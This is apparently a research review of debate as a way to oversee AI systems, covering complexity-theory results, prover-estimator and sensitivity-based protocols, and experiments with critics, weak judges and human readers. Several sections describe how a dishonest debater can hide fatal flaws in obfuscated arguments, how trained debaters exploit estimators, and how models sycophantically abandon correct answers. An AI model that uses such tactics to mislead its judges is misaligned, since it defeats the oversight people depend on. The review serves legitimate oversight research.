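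Hussain and Nielbo found a similar limit when they asked models to reason through a question before responding to other models' answers. In MMLU subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer, this reasoning helped them keep 7.2 percentage points more of their correct answers and accept 9.6 points more corrections. On hard science questions and factual recall, it did not improve both. Five prompts without the reasoning step, including one that told models to change their answer only for a reason they could name, helped models keep more correct answers but also made them accept fewer corrections.

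*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by showing them answers, without reasons, from six simulated peers. The models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when every peer was wrong, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when every peer was right. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a prompt to reflect and revise reliably reduced the losses while preserving the corrections.

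*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training a model to resist pressure can also make it worse at correcting its errors when it receives relevant evidence. It measures this separately from giving in without new information, so a model can't score well simply by refusing to change its answer.

Reasoning also appears to offer little protection against misleading material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) scored 45,402 answers to a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the red herring reduced their accuracy as much as it did for models with no reasoning mode.

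*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off. In both modes, sources with impossible statistics influenced the models almost as much as sources with valid ones. A critic that invents a figure may therefore mislead even a judge with thinking on, unless the judge can look the figure up.

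## What debate theory promises a judge who can check only one step

In theory, a judge who can look up only one figure can settle a dispute about a much larger claim. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using this idea to train AI systems, so that people could supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. Two copies of a system answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

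"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each reply answers the one before it instead of listing everything there is to say about the two places, so the debate follows a single path through all the possible arguments until it reaches a point the judge can settle. If both sides always choose their best reply, that path is evidence about the whole argument.

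Irving and colleagues rely on competition between two debaters to expose errors. Their central hypothesis is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The debaters don't have to disagree, and both may give the same answer.

### One wrong number among 1,024

Suppose a system gives 51,300 as the sum of 1,024 numbers, when the true total is 51,200. The judge can add two numbers and look up one number on the list, but has no time to add all 1,024. The system must state a subtotal for each half of the list, and the subtotals must add up to its total. It gives 25,700 for the first 512 numbers and 25,600 for the rest.

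The opponent has worked out that the first half actually adds up to 25,600, so it disputes that half. The system splits those 512 numbers into two groups of 256 and states a subtotal for each, and the opponent again names the one it disputes. Each round halves the disputed group until, after ten rounds, only one number is left. The system claims that this number is 147, but the judge checks the list and sees that it is 47.

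If the system's total is wrong, at least one of its subtotals must be wrong too, because two right subtotals never add up to a wrong total. An opponent that knows which one is wrong can trace the error down to a single number. If the original total is right, an honest system gives right subtotals throughout, and the judge finds a right number whichever halves the opponent disputes. Forcing the opponent to object to a right answer does no harm here, because the objection leads to a fact that the judge can check.

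Adding the list of 1,024 numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on takes 1,023 sums. Requiring an objection to every sum would take 1,023 objections and 1,023 verdicts. The halving game needs ten objections, one at each level, and the judge checks ten small sums and one number. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, a correct total would almost certainly fail when every sum is challenged, but only about 10% of the time in the halving game.

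Doubling the list adds just one round. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below some limit. With a limit of about a billion, thirty rounds would leave the judge with one number to test.

One objection can be enough for a judge to decide a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other names a single faulty step. If the computation has 1,024 steps, each with a yes-or-no result, the judge reads 13 bits: ten to identify the disputed step, one for its result and two for its inputs. A computation of about a million steps requires 23 bits. The opponent still has to go through all the steps to find the faulty one. The method depends on the opponent objecting to the right step, and objecting to every claim adds nothing.

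### What debate could decide in principle

Irving and colleagues described the power of debate in the language of computational complexity, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. Two classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

- **NP** contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding an exam timetable without clashes may be hard, for example, but checking a finished one is easy.
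- **PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves, by trying every line of play and reusing the same memory.

In the theory, a polynomial-time program H takes the place of the human judge. A single unopposed adviser can offer a proof x for question q, and the answer is "yes" if some x makes H accept:

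∃x H(q, x)

This gives NP. With an opponent who may reply with any y, the adviser needs a statement that survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

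The comparison with NP assumes that the lone adviser hands over a proof and answers no questions. Chen, Kalai and Xi point out in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that a judge who can question a single adviser also reaches PSPACE, by a classic theorem. But that theorem requires an explicit mathematical description of the computation, and nobody can write one for human judgement. Debate works even when the judge is a black box, so the debaters can get verdicts without knowing how the judge reaches them. Chen and colleagues also show that one adviser is enough in some cases where a few wrong human judgements would not change the answer, because the judge can then rely on spot checks.

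The PSPACE result rests on demanding assumptions:

- Both debaters find the best possible move at every turn, however much computation that takes.
- They are equally capable, and each tries only to win, so they do not collude.
- The judge follows the rules and decides the final point correctly.
- The claim divides into parts that settle it, and the debaters can't change what they have already said.

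Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They note that splitting a claim into parts works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work when a judge has to weigh different kinds of evidence.

In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, an honest debater won more often when the liar had to commit to an answer in advance. The judge was a program that classified handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images if the liar had to name a digit in advance, and on 74.4% if it didn't. The debaters were search programs that could test their moves on the judge, and they couldn't lie about a pixel, so the result is weak evidence about debates in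 words.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

The opponent in the summation example could add up each half to find the error, but in many disputes an opponent may know that a claim is false without knowing which part is wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people in 2020 and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They named this the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update*.

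For example, a quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can split the claim into two parts, that the number has no factors below some value X and that it has none above X. Both debaters know that at least one part is false. The opponent would have to find a factor to say which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for numbers of this size, so the opponent can only guess. If an argument has 1,024 parts and one is false, guessing leads the judge to the false part about once in 1,024 debates. In the others, the judge checks a true statement and the false claim wins.

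A judge who can check only one step can't simply accept an opponent's complaint that there must be an error somewhere in a long argument. A dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about a correct argument, so accepting it would overturn correct claims. But ignoring the complaint would let wrong claims stand.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the prime-number argument would fool a careful judge, since the honest debater could explain why its flaw is so hard to find. But they found no such explanation in their physics debates, where they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong, uses it to support that answer, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises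 to support almost anything.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that only a large number of flaws would break it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge.

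### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, removed the need for the opponent to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only states probabilities:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states how likely the claim is to be true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
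3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. The prover is paid if these new probabilities move the estimate for the claim in the direction it predicted, and loses if they move it the other way.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new estimate.

Suppose a claim requires ten subclaims to be true, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false, giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while still rejecting the whole claim. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, but the estimate is then only 10 points too low, so the prover gains little. If the prover hides the flaw the same way again, the error shrinks to about 1 point.

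An honest argument that needs all ten subclaims faces the same difficulty, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on each. The guarantee for honest provers therefore has two conditions. The first is stability, which means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. If the conclusion follows the majority of studies in a field and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is only about 4, however many studies there are. The second condition is that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument.

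If both conditions hold, an honest prover has a positive expected payoff against any estimator. If the prover is dishonest, an estimator with somewhat more computation can keep the prover's average payoff low, even when the argument is unstable. The protocol can therefore keep out false claims with unstable arguments, but it may also reject a true claim whose only available argument is unstable.

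The guarantee against dishonest provers is an average over many questions, so any single result may still be wrong. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. Going from two subclaims to five multiplies that factor by 512. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

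Prover-estimator debate also contains no counter-arguments, since the estimator gives no reasons why a subclaim might be false. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem how to restore counter-arguments without losing the protection against obfuscation.

### The instance-optimal protocol of October 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the opponent a simpler task. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The process repeats until a person judges the last subclaim.

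Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the proposer says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a paper that doesn't support the claim, even if it knows nothing about the papers. If the proposer says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and the opponent can reject the argument as too sensitive.

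The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the ρ of prover-estimator debate. If an argument has d levels and a sensitivity of at most ρ at each, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 200 separate debates would expose the claim about 96% of the time. Checking every subclaim at the bottom of a three-level argument with 99 branches at each split would take about 970,000 judgements.

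Li and colleagues proved that their guarantee holds for each individual question, and that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They also proved that if human judgement is a black box, no protocol can reliably find the flaw with fewer than about ρᵈ judgements, which is why they call their protocol instance-optimal.

Prover-estimator debate does not help with the summation example. Each total depends on both halves, so ρ is 2, and the chance of finding the incorrect number after ten random choices may be only 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰). The opponent in the 2018 game does far better because it knows which half is wrong. One false step can likewise ruin a mathematical proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check proofs and using prover-estimator debate for less exact claims.

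### From theorems to trained models

These protocols are rules for training, and their guarantees apply to debaters that follow particular strategies. A developer who prompts two existing models to disagree has no assurance that either will follow those strategies. The theorems therefore do not predict a repair rate or a damage rate for such a system. They also do not show how often current models' arguments are stable, or how often a model that suspects an error can find it.

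Training may also fail to produce the right strategies. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters that have to learn from the judge's verdicts what it will accept. They constructed problems on which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also found problems that debaters can learn with d mistakes under a perfect judge, but on which k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of mistakes caused by k wrong labels can stay close to k over a long run.

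In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) applied prover-estimator training to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using reading comprehension questions. Larger models judged the final subclaims in place of people. The debaters exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies instead of learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, and argue that small scale is not the whole explanation. But before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about much more capable models.

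A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to test these assumptions for their own system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires evidence that training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies and that human judgements reliably reward correct answers. The theorems assume that the judge is reliable, so this has to be tested in experiments such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

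## Critics who must disagree and critics who may agree

A critic that must disagree objects to every claim, so the judge can rely only on the critic's reasons. This matters most when the judge is weaker than the critic and has trouble assessing those reasons.

Early debate experiments often assigned debaters their positions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried a version in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, write that debate had little or no advantage there when the judge could see all the material. They add that assigned positions can distort the comparison with consultancy, the baseline in which a single adviser argues unopposed, because consultancy looks worse than it is when the adviser has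 to defend answers it doesn't believe. In their own experiment, the proposer picked its answer and the critic could agree with it.

### A free critic and a weaker judge

A strong model, the proposer, writes an answer. A critic running on the same model reads it, says whether it agrees, and gives its reasons. The two then exchange arguments without changing position, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The instructions describe this as a collaborative review. The critic wins if it agrees with a right answer and loses if it objects to a right answer or misses a fault, so it has no reason to object for the sake of it. In consultancy, the proposer defends the same kind of answer without a critic.

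Elasky and colleagues used two sets of tasks whose answers a program can check. CodeContests+ provided 976 competitive programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests. ARC-AGI-2 provided 120 puzzles, where a model must infer a rule from a few example grids and produce the exact output grid for a new input. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic can't help by revealing a hidden document.

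The results use macro-F1, a score that punishes a judge for favouring one verdict. For each label, "correct" and "incorrect", the calculation is

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

where h is the number of times the judge used the label rightly, f the number of times it used it wrongly, and m the number of times it should have used it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 74 of 100 programs are right and a lazy judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 74%, but its F1 is 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

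| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, points | Wrong answers accepted, % of all verdicts | Right answers rejected, % of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 |
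| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 |

Debate helped on three pairings and made no significant difference on the other two. On those three, the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The drop is larger as a share of wrong answers. About 26% of the largest Qwen model's programs were wrong, so its judge went from accepting roughly 61% of the wrong programs to 33%. Accuracy on that pairing rose 7.4 points, from 80.5% to 87.9%, a much smaller gain than in macro-F1.

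These judges label answers but don't correct them. If a developer used the labels to reward a model during training, the main benefit would be rewarding fewer wrong answers.

### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the three successful pairings from the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of repeating it.

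The researchers measured the critic's advantage by comparing its verdicts with those of a judge that saw only the proposed answer. The larger Qwen critic scored about 0.86 in macro-F1, by the study's counts, against 0.66 for its judge. The gpt-oss critic scored slightly below its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic scored 0.7 points above. All five strong models were better at checking answers than at producing them, but the size of that gap did not predict the critic's advantage.

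One programming problem illustrates both conditions. The task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or to report that no such tree exists. The program rejected only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up a new three-node case, traced the program on it and found the fault.

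A gpt-oss judge, by contrast, dismissed a good objection. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic named that input, though it misreported what the program would print. The judge then described a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, to see how often the judge had done its own checking. The larger Qwen judge had done so in 99% of these transcripts under consultancy and 98% under debate. The weaker judges did less of their own checking when the transcript included a critic. The rate dropped from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate for the gpt-oss judge, and from 67% to 53% for the smallest Qwen judge. No person has checked Opus's labels, so the exact rates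 are less reliable than the large differences between judges.

The two unsuccessful pairings met neither condition, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. Both pairings also involved code and relatively weak judges. Elasky and colleagues warn that their explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. They advise developers to test the critic and judge on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong before relying on debate.

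### One objection was enough

Argument after the critic's opening statement had almost no effect on judges. On the three successful pairings, judges who read the whole debate and judges who read only the answer and the critic's opening gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The two groups' scores did not differ measurably.

Without rebuttals, debate also used fewer tokens than consultancy. On the larger Qwen pairing, a full debate used about 60,300 tokens per problem and scored 0.833, consultancy used 38,000 and scored 0.692, and a single objection with no rebuttals used 30,600 and scored 0.846. Extra computation therefore does not explain the gain over consultancy on that pairing. Adding a second consultant also did not significantly raise consultancy's score. But Elasky and colleagues did not test a majority vote over repeated judgements of the same answer, which is the harder baseline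 to beat.

The wording of the judge's instructions accounted for about half of that pairing's gain. The main prompt told the judge to trace an example itself, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, and to find a specific failing input before rejecting a program. This sometimes led the judge to invent a fault. Proposer and critic had both correctly called one program right, but the judge claimed that it would overwrite the last item in a list, which the line above made impossible. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while the debate score rose only from 0.833 to 0.847. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more dependable estimate. But the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format.

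A stronger judge also reduced the benefit. When the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the same transcripts, consultancy scored 0.805 and debate 0.837. Debate's advantage was 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 points with the simpler one, and the smaller advantage was no longer significant. Debate scores barely changed across these versions. On the successful pairings, judges that read the critic's opening scored within 3 points of the critic, so the critic's ability seems to have limited the judges' scores. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict without a judge.

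The quality of the answer key matters too. In an earlier test on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the judge accepted 90% of the programs marked wrong when it saw a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty task descriptions and tests, which had marked some programs wrong even though they followed the instructions correctly. They later found quality problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

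### What forcing the critic would change

The study had no forced critic, but its counts show how forcing could make objections a less reliable sign of error. The larger Qwen critic objected to about 23% of the programs, and 85% of those were wrong. A forced critic would have objected to every program, and 26% of them were wrong. Across the five pairings, 67% to 97% of the objections from critics that were free to agree were to wrong answers.

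Free critics also missed many faults. The Claude critic endorsed about half of the wrong puzzle answers, and the gpt-oss critic endorsed about half of the wrong programs. In the transcripts that Claude Opus reviewed, critics that endorsed a wrong answer had nearly always adopted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within it. This is the strongest argument for forcing an objection, because a critic that must argue against the answer may look outside that framing.

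Requiring critics to disagree would produce more false objections to right answers. Critics who were free to agree made such objections in 0.8% to 1.7% of cases on the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on code. One critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that updated a count, and concluded that the program failed. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge who can't run the program can easily believe a wrong trace, whereas a false rule in a puzzle is easy to expose because there are several example grids to check it against. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend letting critics agree, but they base this on the errors they saw and did not test critics who must disagree.

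### Forced opposition on questions of opinion

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested forced opposition on questions with no right answers. Pairs of models discussed 50 survey questions, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8 27B and Inkling. Qian went back to chosen points in 300 existing discussions and told one model to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering. The other model did not see this instruction.

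| | Original discussion | With forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger strongly agrees | 52.3% | 0% |
| Recipient strongly agrees with the challenger's reply | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Recipient leans towards disagreeing with it | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Recipient changes its answer | 6.4% | 7.7% |

The instruction greatly changed the conversation but hardly affected the answers. The difference of 1.3 percentage points amounts to about four more changes in 300 cases. Forced opposition did weaken Qwen's support for its earlier reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen's rating of its own previous statement fell from 6.76 to 5.54 after a forced argument and to 6.26 after the original one. Inkling's rating hardly changed.

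These changes are small compared with the flip rates in *Who Flips?*, and several differences could explain the gap. Qian's models reasoned before replying, and they could see their own initial answers, which made a model less likely to change its answer in Ni's experiment. They were also replying to another participant, and nobody asked them to name the correct answer in light of new reasoning. Opinions may be steadier than guesses about facts, too.

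The result also doesn't show that forced opposition is useless as a check. Opinions aren't right or wrong answers, so a model that keeps its opinion has neither preserved a correct answer nor failed to fix an error. The experiment had no separate judge, so it measured only whether an objection changed the opinion of the model it addressed. The result does show that the amount of disagreement in a transcript is a poor guide to whether any model reconsidered.

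Most of the real changes came when a model conceded a point. In the main study, when one model pushed back and a second then strongly agreed with it, the second changed its answer in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the mix of models. In one case, the first model raised the ordinary reading of the survey question, which the second had overlooked. Qian suggests that such omissions are rare when all the models work from the same prompt and knowledge, and that giving them different information would help more than telling them to disagree.

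### Agreeable and combative debaters

A range of milder instructions lies between free and forced critics. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight prompts for debaters. The "troublemaker" at one end put accuracy first even if it had to disagree, and the "peacemaker" at the other tried to please the other debaters even if that meant disregarding the facts. The troublemaker could still agree, so it is closer to a free critic than to a forced one.

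Yao and colleagues tried every combination of the eight prompts in debates between two models. Pairs of peacemakers usually did badly because they tended to settle on wrong answers. The best combinations often mixed the two types, and the researchers recommend such a mix, arguing that some willingness to agree lets a debater accept a correction.

The evidence for mixing is weak. On CommonsenseQA, two copies of Qwen3 32B scored 83.6% without special prompts. With the 45 combinations of prompts, they scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, so the best combination gained about a quarter of a point. When Qwen debated Llama 3.3 70B, the range was wider, from 79.0% to 82.1%, and the top score came from two troublemakers, not a mixture. In a debate between one Llama and two Qwen models, a mixture scored highest. Picking the best of many combinations on the same questions also favours lucky results.

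None of these two-model debates reached the 85.5% that Qwen scored alone. Adding a judge to the debate between two copies of Qwen raised that debate's score to 86.7%, and making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect. The prompts therefore did more to prevent bad debates than to make debate better than a single answer.

The choice of models may matter more than how they debate. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had models discuss logic puzzles in which some characters always lie, some always tell the truth and one may do either. The models were free to agree or disagree. Success depended mainly on the models' reasoning ability and the diversity of the group, while the order of discussion and whether models saw one another's confidence had limited effects. Pressure from a majority also discouraged models from correcting errors on their own.

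### Judging biases after a critic joins

A critic can also affect a judge regardless of the quality of its objection. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model compare two responses to the same request and score them. A second model, encouraged to reach a different judgement, then criticised the first model's judgement and gave its own. The first model could keep or revise its scores, and the exchange lasted three rounds.

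The researchers looked for four biases by changing something that should not affect the verdict:

- They swapped the order of the two responses.
- They made one response longer without improving it.
- They added a statement that most people preferred one response.
- They had the judge reason through the task before reading the responses.

All four biases grew after the first exchange with the critic. Consistency, measured by how often the verdict stayed the same, fell by about 8 points on average, and later rounds brought little or no recovery. For example, DeepSeek V3 gave the same verdict after the responses swapped places 82.1% of the time when it judged alone, but 71.5% of the time after one exchange with a critic running on the same model.

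It isn't clear how much of this came from urging the critic to differ, because Ma and colleagues had no version without the urging. Some of the fall may also be random variation. A discussion has more steps where two runs can diverge, and the measure would count any divergence as bias.

Tests with a critic altered to ignore the order of the responses suggest that the critic's own bias is part of the cause. When the order changed, GPT-4o mini's consistency was 79.3% alone, 64.8% after three rounds with a copy of itself, and 83.1% after three rounds with the altered critic. But on a second dataset, Llama 3.3 70B's consistency still fell from 82.3% to 78.8% with the altered critic, though it fell further with ordinary ones.

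When comparing two responses, a panel of independent judges did less harm than a conversation with a critic asked to disagree. When several models judged independently and another model chose among their verdicts or wrote its own, average consistency was only 1.4 points lower than with a single judge.

### Advisers who may concede

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced competitive debate with cooperation. Two strong models, the advisers, answer a question independently. If their answers differ, each looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion continues until they agree or reach five turns. A weak judge then reads it and gives the final answer. In competitive debate, both advisers must defend their original answers to the end.

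The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which one adviser had been right and the other wrong. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, which answered only about 20% of the questions correctly without help.

| Average over two pairs of advisers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate, neither adviser may concede | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
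| Cooperation, either adviser may concede | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's original answer | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate by 12.9 points on average and did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two original answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Always taking the stronger adviser's first answer would have beaten cooperation too, though a developer would need to know which adviser was stronger.

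The gain also depended heavily on the advisers. It was 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of discussions. In the cases Jiang and colleagues report, the judge accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time, so the advisers almost entirely determined the outcome.

Counts of how often each adviser kept or changed its answer give a repair rate and a damage rate for each turn:

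| Adviser | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% | 52% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% | 64% |

GPT-4o gave up its answer almost regardless of which adviser was right, while Kimi K2 was much more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. These rates of correcting wrong answers are inflated, because an adviser with a wrong answer always faced one with the right answer. Advisers who cooperate can also agree on a wrong answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, Claude was right 64% of the time before its discussion with GPT-4o. The judge was right about 38% of the time after the discussion, compared with 57% when it read the two models' independent arguments.

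When GPT-4o and Claude were the advisers, a stronger judge did about 3 to 4 points better with debate than with cooperation. Perhaps a stronger judge can learn from a conflict that a weaker one can't follow. The researchers also assume that the advisers are honest. A dishonest adviser could persuade the other to concede, and the judge would then see them agree and have no warning.

Jiang and colleagues come closest to comparing forced and free critics on questions with known answers, but their cooperating advisers were not only allowed to concede. They also had a shared goal and instructions to look for a crux, and any of these could have produced the gain. The debaters were also defending answers they had reached themselves, whereas a forced critic may have to attack an answer it would otherwise support. By contrast, GPT-3 did better when forced to argue both sides in Jung and colleagues'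 experiment, but there one model wrote both sides and a program weighed them.

None of these studies compares how many verdicts the same judge gets right and wrong when the same critic reviews the same claims twice, once free to agree and once required to disagree. Elasky and colleagues' tasks would suit such a test, because their results for critics who were free to agree already provide half of it.

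## People judging between opposing arguments

In most experiments with forced counter-arguments, the judge is a model. Carro, Mester and colleagues, who had earlier staged debates on moral dilemmas, used human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), with model judges for comparison. The human experiments had 507 participants.

The questions concern ten technologies that few people follow closely, such as supersonic aircraft and exascale computers. Each question pairs a true statement with a false one. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded research into them and then concluded that they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had to defend one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement,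 rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and answered again. They were told not to look anything up. In the consultancy version, one copy of Claude argued for either the true or the false statement and answered the participant's questions.

Among the 92 people who only read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. If debate had no effect, the probability of a change at least this large would be 0.028 (the p-value). Among the 80 people in the consultancy version, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence still rose more than the debate readers' did, from 57 to 73 compared with 58 to 68.

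The debate readers corrected 19 of their 54 wrong answers and changed 4 of their 38 right answers to wrong ones, for a repair rate of 35%, a damage rate of 11% and a break-even accuracy of 77%. Two further groups answered again after reading a debate and before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither rise was significant. Across all 324 readers, 58 of 167 wrong answers became right and 25 of 157 right answers became wrong. The overall gain was therefore 10 points, compared with 16 in the first group, and the break-even accuracy was 69%.

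Starting accuracy was low partly because of the study's design. Each false statement fits a false general belief, such as the belief that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the researchers selected participants so that about half held such a belief. Among the 92 debate readers, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% for those who held the false belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% for the others. The debater defending the false statement also had to stay consistent with the false belief, which in the aircraft example meant explaining away Concorde. Readers may find it harder to settle disputes in which the known facts are more evenly balanced.

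### Votes, discussions and related questions

Carro and colleagues later sorted 216 of the readers into 72 groups of three who had seen the same debate. A simple majority of each group was right 43.1% of the time before reading and 62.5% after. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest accuracy of any method with people. After reading, the weighted vote was right for only two more groups than the simple majority. Voting did not help before people read the debate, because a majority of people who are each right less than half the time is usually wrong.

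In the groups that discussed the debate, accuracy did not improve (it went from 63.0% to 62.2%), but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Confidence was still somewhat related to accuracy. Readers who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for readers overall, but only 28% of readers were that confident.

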